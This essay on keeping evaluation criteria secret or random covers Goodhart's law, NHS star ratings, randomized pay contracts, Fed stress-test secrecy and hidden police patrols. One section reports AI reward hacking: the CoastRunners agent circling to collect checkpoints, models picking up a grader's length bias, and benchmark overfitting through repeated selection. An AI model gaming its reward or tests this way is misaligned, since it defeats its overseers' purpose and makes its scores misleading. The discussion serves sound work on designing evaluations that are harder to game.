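# Keeping Evaluation Criteria Secret, Random or Unwritten to Resist Gaming

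## What can be hidden in an evaluation, and from whom

An evaluation gives a score to a person, an organization or a machine, and someone uses the score to decide who gets a job, which hospital managers keep theirs, or which version of an AI model a company releases. The *target* is what the evaluator cares about, and the *measure* is the score that stands in for it. *Gaming* means raising the measure without a matching gain in the target, and people tend to do it when it is easier than improving the target. One old defense is to keep part of the evaluation secret, leave part of it to chance, or never write the criteria down.

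An unseen exam is an everyday example. The school publishes the syllabus but keeps the questions secret until the day of the exam. Students know what the course covers and what a good answer looks like, so only the list of questions is hidden from them. Suppose the syllabus has 40 topics and the exam has eight questions, each on a different topic. A student who sees the questions in advance can prepare eight answers and score full marks while knowing only a fifth of the subject. If the questions stay secret and the examiners draw the eight topics at random, a student's expected mark equals the share of the syllabus they have learned, so the way to raise it is to learn more topics. The actual mark also depends on luck. A student who has learned half the topics will be able to answer three, four or five of the questions about three times in four, and more or fewer the rest of the time.

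People can game an evaluation without breaking any rules. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) gives the example of a borrower who opens new credit card accounts to lower the share of available credit in use. This raises the borrower's credit score but doesn't make repayment more likely. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, list three common forms of gaming: moving effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure, exploiting the rules of classification, and timing decisions to catch a temporary reward.

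### Goodhart's law

The underlying problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Marilyn Strathern later generalized this into the familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. (Her "target" is a number to hit, which in the vocabulary above is the measure.) The social scientist Donald Campbell arguably described the problem before Goodhart. In his version, the more a social decision depends on an indicator, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt it.

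Several different things go wrong under this one name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the target plus some error, *M = G + noise*. Whoever picks the highest *M* also picks the luckiest noise. If ability and noise follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate ten points above average on the measure is, on average, only five points above average on the target. No inexact measure escapes this.
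- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds at ordinary values fails at extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- **Causal.** The evaluator's own action breaks the link. Engineers who use a model of wind speeds to crowd windmills into one area change the wind speeds there.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with other goals acts on the measure. The standard story, possibly a legend, has British officials in colonial India paying for dead cobras and local people breeding cobras to collect the money.

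Secrecy mainly affects the adversarial kind. A secret test contains as much noise as a public one, and the gauge fails in a gale whether or not anyone knows the formula. All four effects grow with *optimization pressure*, the amount of effort, selection or training directed at raising the measure.

### Bentham's examinations and England's hospitals

Ederer and colleagues trace the idea of unpredictable tests back to the philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, who argued for them in an 1830 plan for selecting civil servants. He reasoned that if candidates cannot know which part of the field the examiners will test, they must work on all of it, "thence making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". He also wanted randomness in inspections.

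Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood revived both ideas for the National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the government gave each NHS trust in England, the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The chief executive of a trust with zero stars could lose their job. In each of the first two years, until about a week before the ratings were published, managers knew only that they would reflect the government's stated priorities. Then the Commission for Health Improvement took over and, in response to calls for transparency, published its lists of targets during the year they applied to. Some people also wanted the full specification and the method of calculation published before each financial year began.

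Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, argued for making assessment less predictable. Bevan had run the commission's office for performance information until the previous September. Their model was the unseen examination, where a student's safest course is to study the whole syllabus. They also retold the story, which they call apocryphal, of a Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. A manager who did not know whether the planners would count tonnes or nails would have had less reason to do that. They wanted uncertainty to be only one part of the system, because an organization that knows the date of an inspection examines itself carefully beforehand, and managers who can predict nothing become fatalistic and treat the assessment as a lottery.

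By 2006 the government had abandoned the stars. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) found that reported performance had improved a great deal. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. But eye clinics in Bristol had met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and an estimated 25 or more patients lost their vision over two years. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) formally states the general point that when a measure omits something that matters, optimization pressure can trade away any amount of it for a small gain in the measure.

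Bevan and Hood pointed out that good figures could result from real improvement, from neglecting whatever wasn't measured, from meeting a target without serving its purpose, or from fabricating data. Neither ministers nor the public could tell which. They again asked for more uncertainty in assessment, this time together with an independent audit of the data. They argue for uncertainty by analogy. The ratings used vague criteria at first and published ones later, but neither article compares the amount of gaming under the two.

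### The parts an evaluator can withhold

A *legible criterion* is stated clearly enough that an outsider could apply it and predict the score. In an *illegible evaluation*, the evaluator deliberately keeps the evaluated party from predicting some part of how it will score. Very few evaluations are completely illegible. The evaluator usually withholds one part and leaves the others open.

| Hidden part | What the evaluated party still knows | Example |
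| --- | --- | --- |
| The questions | The subject and the standard of a good answer | The unseen examination |
| The weights or formula | Which things count | The nail factory, if its manager cannot tell whether tonnes or nails will count |
| The time, and the choice of whom to test | The rules, in full | Unannounced visits to care homes; unmarked speed cameras |
| The wording of the criteria | The general aim | NHS star ratings in their first two years |

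These differ in how much the evaluated party must take on trust. A driver who passes an unmarked speed camera knows the exact limit and can contest the fine, while a hospital manager who has only "government priorities" to go on can contest very little. Hidden weights fall somewhere in between. In the model that Ederer and colleagues analyze, a cautious worker who does not know which of two tasks will pay more spreads effort over both. Courts often prefer a vaguely worded standard to a precise rule, and one explanation is that people find it harder to satisfy the letter of a standard while defeating its purpose.

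An evaluator may need to keep the secret from others besides the evaluated party. Managers and regulators who run an assessment sometimes have careers that depend on the results, or can be bribed. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) makes this point and recommends four strategies that matter here.

*Secrecy* works when people understand the goal but do not know the measure. If students did not even know the subject of a test, they would have no reason to study for it. Secrecy becomes less effective over time because people infer what counts from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore thinks it works best for a measure that the evaluator uses once and then replaces, as schools do when they write new exams each year. *Randomization* leaves the measures public but makes the weights or the reward formula uncertain. This reduces the average benefit of gaming, but random weights reflect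 the evaluator's priorities less closely than chosen ones, and people may find them unfair.

In *diversification*, the evaluator adds more measures without hiding anything, so that there is less to gain from gaming any one of them and fewer things go unmeasured. This fails when the same trick works on every measure. For example, testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat in all of them.

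*Post hoc specification* means choosing the measure after everyone has acted, so that the evaluator can see which measures people gamed and discard them. Manheim is wary of this because an evaluator who has seen the results can pick criteria that justify a decision already made or reward a friend. As safeguards, he proposes announcing the procedure beforehand, restricting the later choice to dropping or reweighting parts of a fixed list, and having an uninvolved third party make that choice.

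### Planners, selectors and training processes

All of this assumes that whatever pushes a score upward would read the criteria if the evaluator published them. Students and hospital managers would, but some other influences on a score would not.

Economists and computer scientists usually have in mind a *planner*, who reads the rules and reasons about them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) gave this figure a standard form, as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule *f* that accepts an applicant (+1) or rejects one (−1). A Contestant whose true features are *x* can present altered features *z* at a cost *c*(*x*, *z*), and picks the *z* that makes *f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*) as large as possible. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a Contestant who would be rejected on *x* games the rule whenever some *z* that *f* accepts costs less than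 2. The Contestant needs to know *f* to make this calculation, and has to guess if the Jury hides it.

Applicants can guess a hidden rule quite well, though. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who try to learn a hidden rule and then game what they have learned. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding a gaming-resistant rule instead of publishing it, and gives a condition under which this price is positive, so publishing is better. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) finds that hiding one fixed rule can work very well against applicants who act alone, but that the advantage disappears once applicants pool a few observations.

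A rule chosen at random for each applicant resists gaming better. In one of Geary and Gouk's examples, the unqualified applicants sit in the middle of a line and the qualified ones at both ends. The best single cut-off has an error rate of 0.61 after gaming. Choosing at random between two cut-offs lowers this to 0.5, even though everyone knows both cut-offs and the odds, because an unqualified applicant can get past one of them but not both.

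A *selector* tries many variants and keeps the best scorer, as an AI company does when it runs dozens of versions of a model on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and releases the winner. It doesn't need to know anything about the criteria. Suppose 200 candidates have each learned a random half of the 40-topic syllabus, and all sit the same secret paper of eight questions. Each has about a 2% chance of being able to answer seven or more, so about four of the 200 will. The top scorer therefore looks nearly perfect despite knowing only half the topics, and has an expected mark of four out of eight on a fresh paper. This is the regressional effect, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its counterpart in AI development, where repeated evaluation and tuning fit a model to a benchmark even when no test question has reached its training data.

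A *training process* adjusts a model according to its scores, so behavior that scored well becomes more frequent. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent rewarded for passing checkpoints learned to circle endlessly, collecting them, instead of finishing the race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats this as the canonical case. Language models trained on another model's grades can similarly pick up the grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers, without being told about them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, groups this with benchmark gaming because both involve optimizing for a proxy, but it does not claim that every case has a single cause.

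Only the planner, then, needs to know the criteria. Selectors and training processes use only scores, so keeping the questions secret does little against a company that can submit as many variants as it likes and get a score for each. To resist selectors and training processes, the evaluator has to limit the scores it gives out or keep changing the questions. One company can be a planner, a selector and the operator of a training process at once, if its staff read a benchmark's description, compare versions on it and train on graded answers.

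When does hiding part of an evaluation resist gaming better than explicit metrics do, and when does it only hide that the decisions are arbitrary?

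## Secret weights and scoring formulas

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools with a weighted formula. In 2013 the weights were 40% for perceived quality, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' success in finding work and 15% for faculty resources. Ederer and colleagues report that some schools responded to such formulas by cutting the number of full-time students, which raised the median test scores and grades of the rest. Others created make-work jobs for their own graduates, who then counted as employed. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent about key methodology details", but it was still publishing the weights three years later.

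If the magazine had hidden the weights, the schools would still have known roughly which things counted and could still have gamed each of them, but they would not have known which kind of gaming raised their scores most. Whether that changes anyone's behavior depends mostly on how they feel about risk and how the score turns into a reward.

### Two tasks and a coin toss

In the model that Ederer and colleagues analyze, an employer hires a worker for a job with two tasks. She can't see his effort, only a measure of the results on each task, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which equals his effort on that task plus a random error. The worker finds one task easier than the other, and only he knows which. If task 1 is the easier one, his disutility from efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂ is ½(*e*₁ + *λe*₂)², where *λ* is how many times more burdensome a unit of effort on task 2 is. The employer wants both tasks done, and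 her benefit is (*δ* × the smaller effort + the larger effort) / (*δ* + 1), so a large *δ* means she cares mainly about the task he puts less effort into.

Under a published linear pay formula, the employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of each task's result. If the two rates are equal, the worker does only the easier task. To make him willing to do both, she has to pay exactly *λ* times as much for the harder one, but she doesn't know which one that is.

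She could try offering a choice of two contracts. Suppose *λ* is 2. Contract A pays 1 per unit of task 1 and 2 per unit of task 2, which suits a worker who finds task 2 harder. Contract B reverses these rates to suit a worker who finds task 1 harder. But a worker who finds task 1 easier will pick contract B, do only task 1, and earn twice as much as under contract A for the same effort. Adjusting the fixed payments can prevent this for one kind of worker but not both. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts gets both kinds to work on both tasks, however slightly the tasks differ in difficulty.

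Under their alternative, the employer announces two pay formulas and in effect tosses a coin to choose between them. One pays *β* per unit of task 1 and *kβ* per unit of task 2, with *k* between −1 and 1, and the other swaps the rates. The worker learns which formula applies only after he has done the work. If he has done only task 1, his pay will be high or low depending on the formula, but if he has done equal amounts of both tasks, he can expect the same pay either way. A worker who dislikes risk will therefore do some of the task he finds harder to make his pay less uncertain.

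The model gives the size of the remaining imbalance. As long as he does some of both tasks, the gap between his two efforts is

*gap* = ln[(*λ* − *k*) / (1 − *kλ*)] / [*rβ*(1 − *k*)],

where *r* measures how much he dislikes risk. The simplest case is *k* = 0, where the coin picks one task and the employer pays for that task only. The gap is then ln(*λ*) / *rβ*. With *λ* = 2 and *β* = 1, the formulas give these efforts:

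| Dislike of risk (*r*) | Effort on the cheap task | Effort on the expensive task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or less | All of it | None |
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.169 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 0.134 | 0.100 |
| Unlimited | 0.111 | 0.111 |

A moderately cautious worker still does far more of the task he prefers, and a bold one ignores the coin completely.

The employer pays for any balance she gets, because the worker wants compensation for the gamble. He also bears more risk from measurement error, since errors in the two measures cancel out less when the formula puts most of its weight on one. Lowering *k* makes the coin toss matter more and the work more balanced, but it also increases the risk from measurement error. For any coin-toss scheme, some published contract gets the same total effort from the worker with less risk.

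Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss's benefits outweigh its drawbacks in three settings, provided the employer cares enough about balance between the tasks. In the first, the worker only slightly prefers one task, so he loses almost nothing by insuring himself against the toss. In the second, the worker greatly dislikes risk and the employer can measure his results accurately. In the third, the measurement errors are small or tend to move together, so weighting both measures would cancel little of the error. In the limit, the employer does as well in these settings as if she knew which task the worker found easier. Their numerical results suggest that the coin toss also helps in less extreme cases.

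The coin toss loses to a published contract if any one of the following is true:

- The worker has no useful secret. Either the employer knows which task he finds cheap, and can publish the right rates, or he finds both equally costly.
- He doesn't dislike risk enough to do any of the expensive task.
- The employer's wish for balance is no stronger than his preference between the tasks (*δ* ≤ *λ*). It is then more efficient to let him specialize.

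The chief executive of an English hospital trust fits the favorable case quite well, because they could lose their job over a zero-star rating and knew far better than the government which targets were easy to meet. A large company does not fit it when the score is one of several hundred small risks the company takes.

These results compare the coin toss only with published formulas that are linear. If the employer in this model could publish any formula, however complicated, one of them would always beat the coin toss, because it could reward each combination of efforts equally well without the gamble. Ederer and colleagues defend the coin toss as much easier to describe and understand, and they cite experiments in which people made worse choices under complex incentive schemes.

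In an earlier version of the paper, the employer doesn't toss a coin but waits for the results and then picks whichever of the two formulas she likes. This works at least as well for her. She will tend to pick the formula that costs her less, so a worker who puts all his effort into one task makes it less likely that she will pay the high rate for that task. Manheim worries that an evaluator who chooses criteria afterwards may use them to reward a friend. That problem doesn't arise here because the model includes nobody the employer wants to favor, and she has committed to the two formulas in advance.

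### When a random formula acts like its average

The bold worker in the top row of the table behaves as if there were no coin. The reason takes one line of algebra, and it applies to any evaluation with a weighted score. Write *x* for the list of results, *w* for the list of weights and *w·x* for the score, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and so on. If the weights are random and nothing the evaluated party does affects the draw, then

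E[*w·x*] = E[*w*]*·x*,

where E means the average over all possible draws. The expected score under random weights equals the score under the average weights. Anyone who simply wants the highest expected score will therefore do exactly what they would have done if the evaluator had published the averages.

Suppose the weights on two tasks are either 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse, with equal chances, and that someone has 10 hours. A unit of task 1 takes one hour and a unit of task 2 takes two. Spending all 10 hours on task 1 yields a score of 9 or 1, which averages 5. Completing the same number of units of each task always yields 3⅓, which removes the risk but lowers the average score by a third.

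Fixed but secret weights work much like random ones, except that the evaluated party responds to its own beliefs about the weights instead of to the lottery. A school that thinks reputation probably counts for about 40% will act as if that figure were public. If its guess is badly wrong, it will put its effort in the wrong place, and that effort will be no more balanced than if the weights had been published.

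Repetition also weakens random weights, because good and bad draws cancel out. If the employer of the worker with *r* = 8 in the table tosses a separate coin for each quarter's pay instead of one for the whole year, the same formula applies to four draws of a quarter the size, and the gap becomes four times as large. It reaches 0.35, which is more than his total effort allows, so he stops doing the harder task altogether. Random weights therefore encourage balance best when the evaluator makes a few large draws, but people are also most likely to find this version unfair. A training process averages over many thousands of attempts, so if the trainer draws new linear weights for each one, the process pushes the model toward whatever does best on the average weights.

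A pass mark changes the result because a narrow pass earns the same reward as an easy one. The expected reward therefore no longer equals the reward for the expected score.

Suppose that a unit of task 1 costs 1 and a unit of task 2 costs 2, and that the evaluator announces that the average of the two results must reach 5. Ten units of task 1 and none of task 2 are enough, at a cost of 10. If the evaluator instead announces that it will draw one task at random and require a result of 5 on that task alone, doing five units of each costs 15 and always passes, while doing five units of task 1 only costs 5 and passes half the time. If passing is worth *V*, the balanced plan yields *V* − 15 and the one-sided plan yields ½*V* − 5 on average, so the balanced plan is better only if *V* is more than 20. When *V* is between 10 and 20, the best plan is to do only task 1.

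Even though nobody in this example dislikes risk, the pass mark makes a random draw encourage balance if the stakes are high enough. The required stakes grow with the number of tasks that might be drawn. With *n* tasks and one draw, preparing a task raises the chance of passing by 1/*n*, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than *V*/*n*, where *V* is the value of passing. A regulator that checks one of 20 requirements at random therefore needs a prize or penalty worth more than 20 times the cost of meeting the most expensive one.

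The evaluator could also have published a rule that both results must reach 5. This rule produces balanced work whenever *V* is more than 15, without relying on luck, so it does better than the random draw with anyone who values passing at between 15 and 20. The draw makes more sense when the evaluator lacks the resources to measure both tasks, as in Edward Lazear's model of testing, where the examiner can test only a limited number of topics.

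### Hidden rules that turn away the right people

A secret rule can fail even when nobody games it, because the people it is meant to let through may need to know it too.

Suppose that a lender wants to accept applicants whose true score is at least 50, and that applicants are willing to raise their scores artificially by up to 10 points to be accepted. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 50, everyone from 40 upwards gets in. If it accounts for this gaming by publishing a cut-off of 60 instead, applicants between 50 and 60 raise their scores to 60, while those below 50 would need more than 10 extra points, which isn't worth it to them. The lender then accepts exactly the people it wanted, even though the rule is public.

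Now suppose the lender keeps the cut-off of 60 secret. If applicants believe it is 55, those between 50 and 55 raise their scores only to 55, those between 55 and 60 do nothing, and the lender rejects them all. If they believe it is 70, everyone between 50 and 60 decides it is out of reach, and the lender rejects the same people. These wrongly rejected applicants are the "price of opacity" that Ghalme and colleagues define.

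Publishing a criterion can also make it more informative. Suppose that a training certificate costs a qualified applicant 1 and an unqualified one 3, and that acceptance is worth 2. If the lender announces that it accepts everyone with the certificate, only qualified applicants will get one. If it says nothing, and applicants think there is a one-in-three chance that the certificate matters, the certificate is worth only ⅔ to them, so nobody gets one and the lender learns nothing from it. Publishing only helps in this way if the certificate is harder for unqualified applicants to get, because if it cost everyone 1, everyone would get it.

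The case for secrecy is strongest when applicants who don't know the criteria do nothing to game them. A secret cut-off of 50 then accepts exactly the right people, and nobody wastes effort. But people competing for loans, jobs or search rankings talk to each other, and Geary and Gouk's result on pooled observations suggests the secret won't last long.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

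Since the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has tested large banks by estimating how much each would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) recounts the history of these tests. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was at the Treasury during the first test in 2009, when regulators examined 19 institutions and told 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion in capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Since 2020, the yearly results have also directly affected each bank's legal capital requirement. The further a bank's capital falls in the hypothetical recession, the more capital it must hold, so a better result is worth a lot of money.

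The Fed published the scenario and an outline of its method, but not the full models that turn a scenario into losses. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said the reason was that with full disclosure, banks could tailor their portfolios to the models and take their risks in areas the test did not capture well. From 2019 the Fed released more, including some equations and the losses its models would project on made-up loan portfolios, but it still held back the complete models.

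Barr describes how some banks gamed the test in the late 2010s. They began buying what they called "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but would have given little real protection, since renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive once a recession started. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem.

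The banks in Barr's story did this while the models were secret. Secrecy did not help much, because the banks only needed to know that the test would feature a deep recession, which it always did. Barr tells the story as a warning about disclosure, and it does show what banks will do when they know what is coming.

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, describe what the Fed loses by keeping its models secret. In their example, a bank chooses between a safe asset, which always pays $1, and a risky one, which pays $2 in normal times and *ω*, an amount between $0 and $1, in a crisis. The bank knows *ω*, but the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model. If the bank holds the risky asset, a crisis also harms society in ways the bank ignores. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test. A bank with the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate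 of *ω* is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost *c*.

Suppose the chance of a crisis is 20% and the damage is $3.50. The bank then always prefers the risky asset, which is better for it by 60 cents plus a fifth of *ω*. But society is better off with the risky asset only if *ω* is at least 50 cents. If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is good enough to pass, even when it knows the asset will be worth almost nothing in a crisis, so it passes without being any safer.

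If the estimate is secret, the bank weighs its gain from passing, *u*, against the cost of failing, *c*. It buys the risky asset only if it thinks the chance of passing is at least *c* / (*u* + *c*). At the borderline value of 50 cents, *u* is 70 cents. If failing also costs 70 cents, the bank needs at least an even chance. So the regulator can get the bank to choose as society would want by setting the pass mark where a borderline asset passes half the time. If the mark is higher, fear of failing will keep the bank from buying some assets that are good for society. The regulator can correct this underinvestment, which secrecy causes, by making the test easier.

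Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, full secrecy always beats full disclosure, but they also find that partial disclosure can be better than either. For example, if failing costs the bank only 10 cents, it will take a borderline asset with a one-in-eight chance of passing. To deter it from buying worse ones, the regulator would have to set a test that fails seven out of eight borderline assets, which wastes many good investments. The regulator may do better to announce only whether its estimate is above or below a certain level. If the announcement is unfavorable, the bank becomes more careful, and the regulator can use an easier test.

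Leitner and Williams's result reverses if the regulator must apply one pass mark to banks that differ enough from each other. No single mark then gives every bank the right degree of caution, and full disclosure beats secrecy. Large American banks differ a great deal in their business, but whether they differ enough has to be measured and can't be worked out from the model. Leitner and Williams cite evidence that the problem they describe is real. Banks seem to have reduced their mortgage lending when they were unsure how the government would regulate certain mortgages.

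### The lawsuit and the 2026 rules

Banks had complained for years that even their best preparations could end in an unexpected and expensive failure. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should publish its draft models and scenarios for public comment. The Fed announced that it would do so, a decision that Barr says it made both in anticipation of the lawsuit and in response to it. It also planned to average each bank's results over two years so that the requirements would change less from year to year.

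In the fall of 2025 the Federal Reserve published its stress test models for comment in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The following February it left banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, when it could recalculate them with models that took account of the comments. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026). He wanted the Fed to use the 2026 test, which reflected the banks' most recent risks, and called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted.

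The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported a vote of 6 to 1. The rules closely follow the 2025 proposals, according to the fullest account, 鲍's Chinese-language *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any major change to the models. Averaging begins in 2028 so that it will use only models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that produces the larger loss will count. This last change makes gaming harder without relying on secrecy, since a hedge against one shock doesn't help if the other causes a larger loss.

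Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for disclosure when the Fed proposed it. She said the tests had always suffered from "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which is published by the American Bankers Association, one of the groups that sued. She was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to get the Fed to act. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that two other governors supported her on similar grounds. Christopher Waller expected more accountability and fairness, and Stephen Miran thought public scrutiny would improve regulation over time. In September 2026 Bowman added that the public would now have more assurance that the capital requirements properly reflect the risks banks take.

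These are mostly arguments about fairness and error, and they would still matter even if every bank gamed the test a little. A secret model may contain mistakes that people outside the Fed can't find because they can't examine it. A bank that has to hold billions of dollars more because of such a mistake can't show that the model is wrong.

Barr (2025) raises ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, three of which concern gaming. He expects banks to move into assets that the published models treat as safer than they are, tidy up their balance sheets for the test, and buy temporary hedges they could not keep up in a real crisis. He argues that restricting how the scenarios can vary from year to year will make this easier. Because every bank will see the same models, many may also crowd into the same assets, which would create a new danger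 for the financial system. Leitner and Williams raise a similar concern about the Fed's earlier, more limited disclosures.

Barr's other objections would apply even if nobody gamed the test. Banks may focus on the Fed's models and neglect their own risk management, and they may hold less capital above the required minimum once they can predict the result. The yearly round of comments will make the models slow to change. Barr points to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose official stress tests became formulaic before 2008 and missed the growing risks. The Fed can't make a published model secret again, at least until the model has changed substantially, so he thinks it should first have asked for comments on whether to disclose the models at all.

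Barr responds to the argument about mistakes by saying that the comments will be one-sided. Banks have an incentive to point out where a model overestimates their losses, but not where it underestimates them. If the Fed corrects only the mistakes it hears about, capital requirements will drift downward. He says this had already begun. The proposed credit, market and operational risk models, applied to the 2024 or 2025 test, would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion across the banks. The Fed expected changes to its model of banks' revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the banks' own estimates.

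It is still unknown how much disclosure will increase gaming. Barr complains that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not try to estimate its effect on capital, though he gives no estimate either. The macro hedges are good evidence that banks will game a test when they can, but only weak evidence that secret models stop them. The worry about one-sided comments is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how clever the banks are.

 

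Averaging the results over two years also makes each draw matter less, as with the quarterly coin tosses. A bad surprise in one year counts half as much against a bank, which is fairer to unlucky banks but deters reckless ones less.

Barr preferred to stop using the test to set capital requirements. The Fed would raise the ordinary requirements to make up the difference and keep the stress test as a way of finding weaknesses. It could then run several scenarios a year and change its models whenever it needed to. He thinks the legal case for publishing the models would also disappear, since they would no longer determine how much capital a bank must hold. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, takes a similar view. Banks would gain much less from gaming such a test. Barr acknowledges that capital requirements would fit each bank's risks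 less closely, and he would let the Fed set individual requirements in exceptional cases to compensate.

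## Random inspections and unannounced tests

Most inspectors can't check everyone. Police forces and food safety agencies usually publish their rules in full and keep secret only when and where they will check next. The people they inspect know exactly what they will be judged on, but have to decide how to behave on days when an inspection is unlikely. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, tests large banks on a known schedule, but it kept secret how it turned a bank's books into a score.

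Someone who decides purely by weighing costs and benefits will comply if

*pK* > *V*,

where *p* is the probability of an inspection, *K* is the penalty for failing it and *V* is the gain from breaking the rule. If inspectors check one party in 20 and miss half of what is wrong, the penalty has to be more than 40 times the gain. Surprise has no term of its own in this condition. It matters because a party that knows the inspector's timetable also knows when *p* is zero.

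### Where to put ten patrols

In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) applied this condition to police patrols and found that hiding them is sometimes a mistake. Suppose that 10 patrols each watch one kilometer of a 100-kilometer road, and that a driver gains 3 from speeding on each kilometer. If the police keep their positions secret, a speeding driver has a one-in-ten chance of a fine on each kilometer. If the fine is 50, the expected fine is 5, more than the gain from speeding, so drivers obey the limit everywhere. If the fine is 20, the expected fine is only 2, so they speed everywhere.

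If the police announce which 10 kilometers of a 100-kilometer road they are patrolling, drivers slow down there and speed on the other 90, whether the fine is 20 or 50. Keeping the positions secret works better when the fine is 50, because drivers then obey the limit on the whole road. When the fine is 20, secrecy would not deter them, so announcing the positions at least prevents speeding on 10 kilometers.

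The police can also announce a stretch of road and hide within it. Lazear cites the California Highway Patrol, which announced on television that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80 over the July 4 weekend of 2004. In the earlier numerical example, 10 patrols hidden within 66 kilometers produce an expected fine of 20 × 10/66, or 3.03, which is just enough to deter violations. The table shows how many kilometers of lawful driving each policy secures.

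| Fine | Hidden anywhere on the road | Hidden within an announced 66 km | Exact positions announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100 km | 66 km | 10 km |
| 20 | 0 km | 66 km | 10 km |

When the fine is too low for complete secrecy to work, the police do best to narrow the area and keep their exact positions within it secret. Without narrowing the area, they need a fine of more than 30, or more than 15 patrols.

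Unlike random weights in a pay formula, secret patrols deter even drivers who don't mind risk. If the police place 10 patrols at random along 100 kilometers of road and the fine is 50, the expected fine is 5 per kilometer of speeding, which affects such a driver exactly as a toll of 5 per kilometer would. The police couldn't collect that toll along the whole road with only 10 patrols.

Drivers also need a roughly correct idea of how many patrols there are. If they think there are only five, they treat a fine of 50 as an expected fine of 2.50 and speed everywhere. When drivers underestimate the number of patrols, the police should publish the number and hide only the patrols' positions.

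A tax authority faces the same choice, but it may have a reason to prefer the policy that leads to more cheating. Suppose that a tax return has 100 items, each with 3 in tax due, that the authority can audit 10 of them, and that the fine is 20 for each false item the auditors find. If the authority hides which items it will audit, taxpayers cheat on everything and pay 200 in fines. If it announces the 10 items, they report those honestly, cheat on the other 90 and pay 30 in tax. Secrecy raises more money here without deterring anyone. Lazear points out that the taxpayers aren't being tricked, since they know the odds and the penalty in advance. Still, an agency with a revenue target would have little interest in announcing its audits, even though that produces more honest returns.

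### Which students should know the questions

The unseen exam depends on the same condition. Suppose the exam has eight questions on different topics from a syllabus of 40, and each question a student can't answer reduces the value of their later prospects by 10 units. If the examiners keep the questions secret, skipping a topic reduces that value by 10 × 8/40, or 2 units, on average. A quick learner who can master a topic with effort equivalent to 1 unit will learn all 40. A slow learner who needs 5 units of effort per topic will learn none, but would learn the eight tested topics if the examiners announced them.

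Here too, the examiners can narrow the area by publishing a list of 15 topics and secretly drawing the eight questions from it. Skipping a listed topic then means an expected loss of 10 × 8/15, or 5.33, so both kinds of student learn all 15. Under complete secrecy only the quick learners study, but they learn 40 topics each, so the class learns more in total than it would with the list if more than three-eighths of the students are quick.

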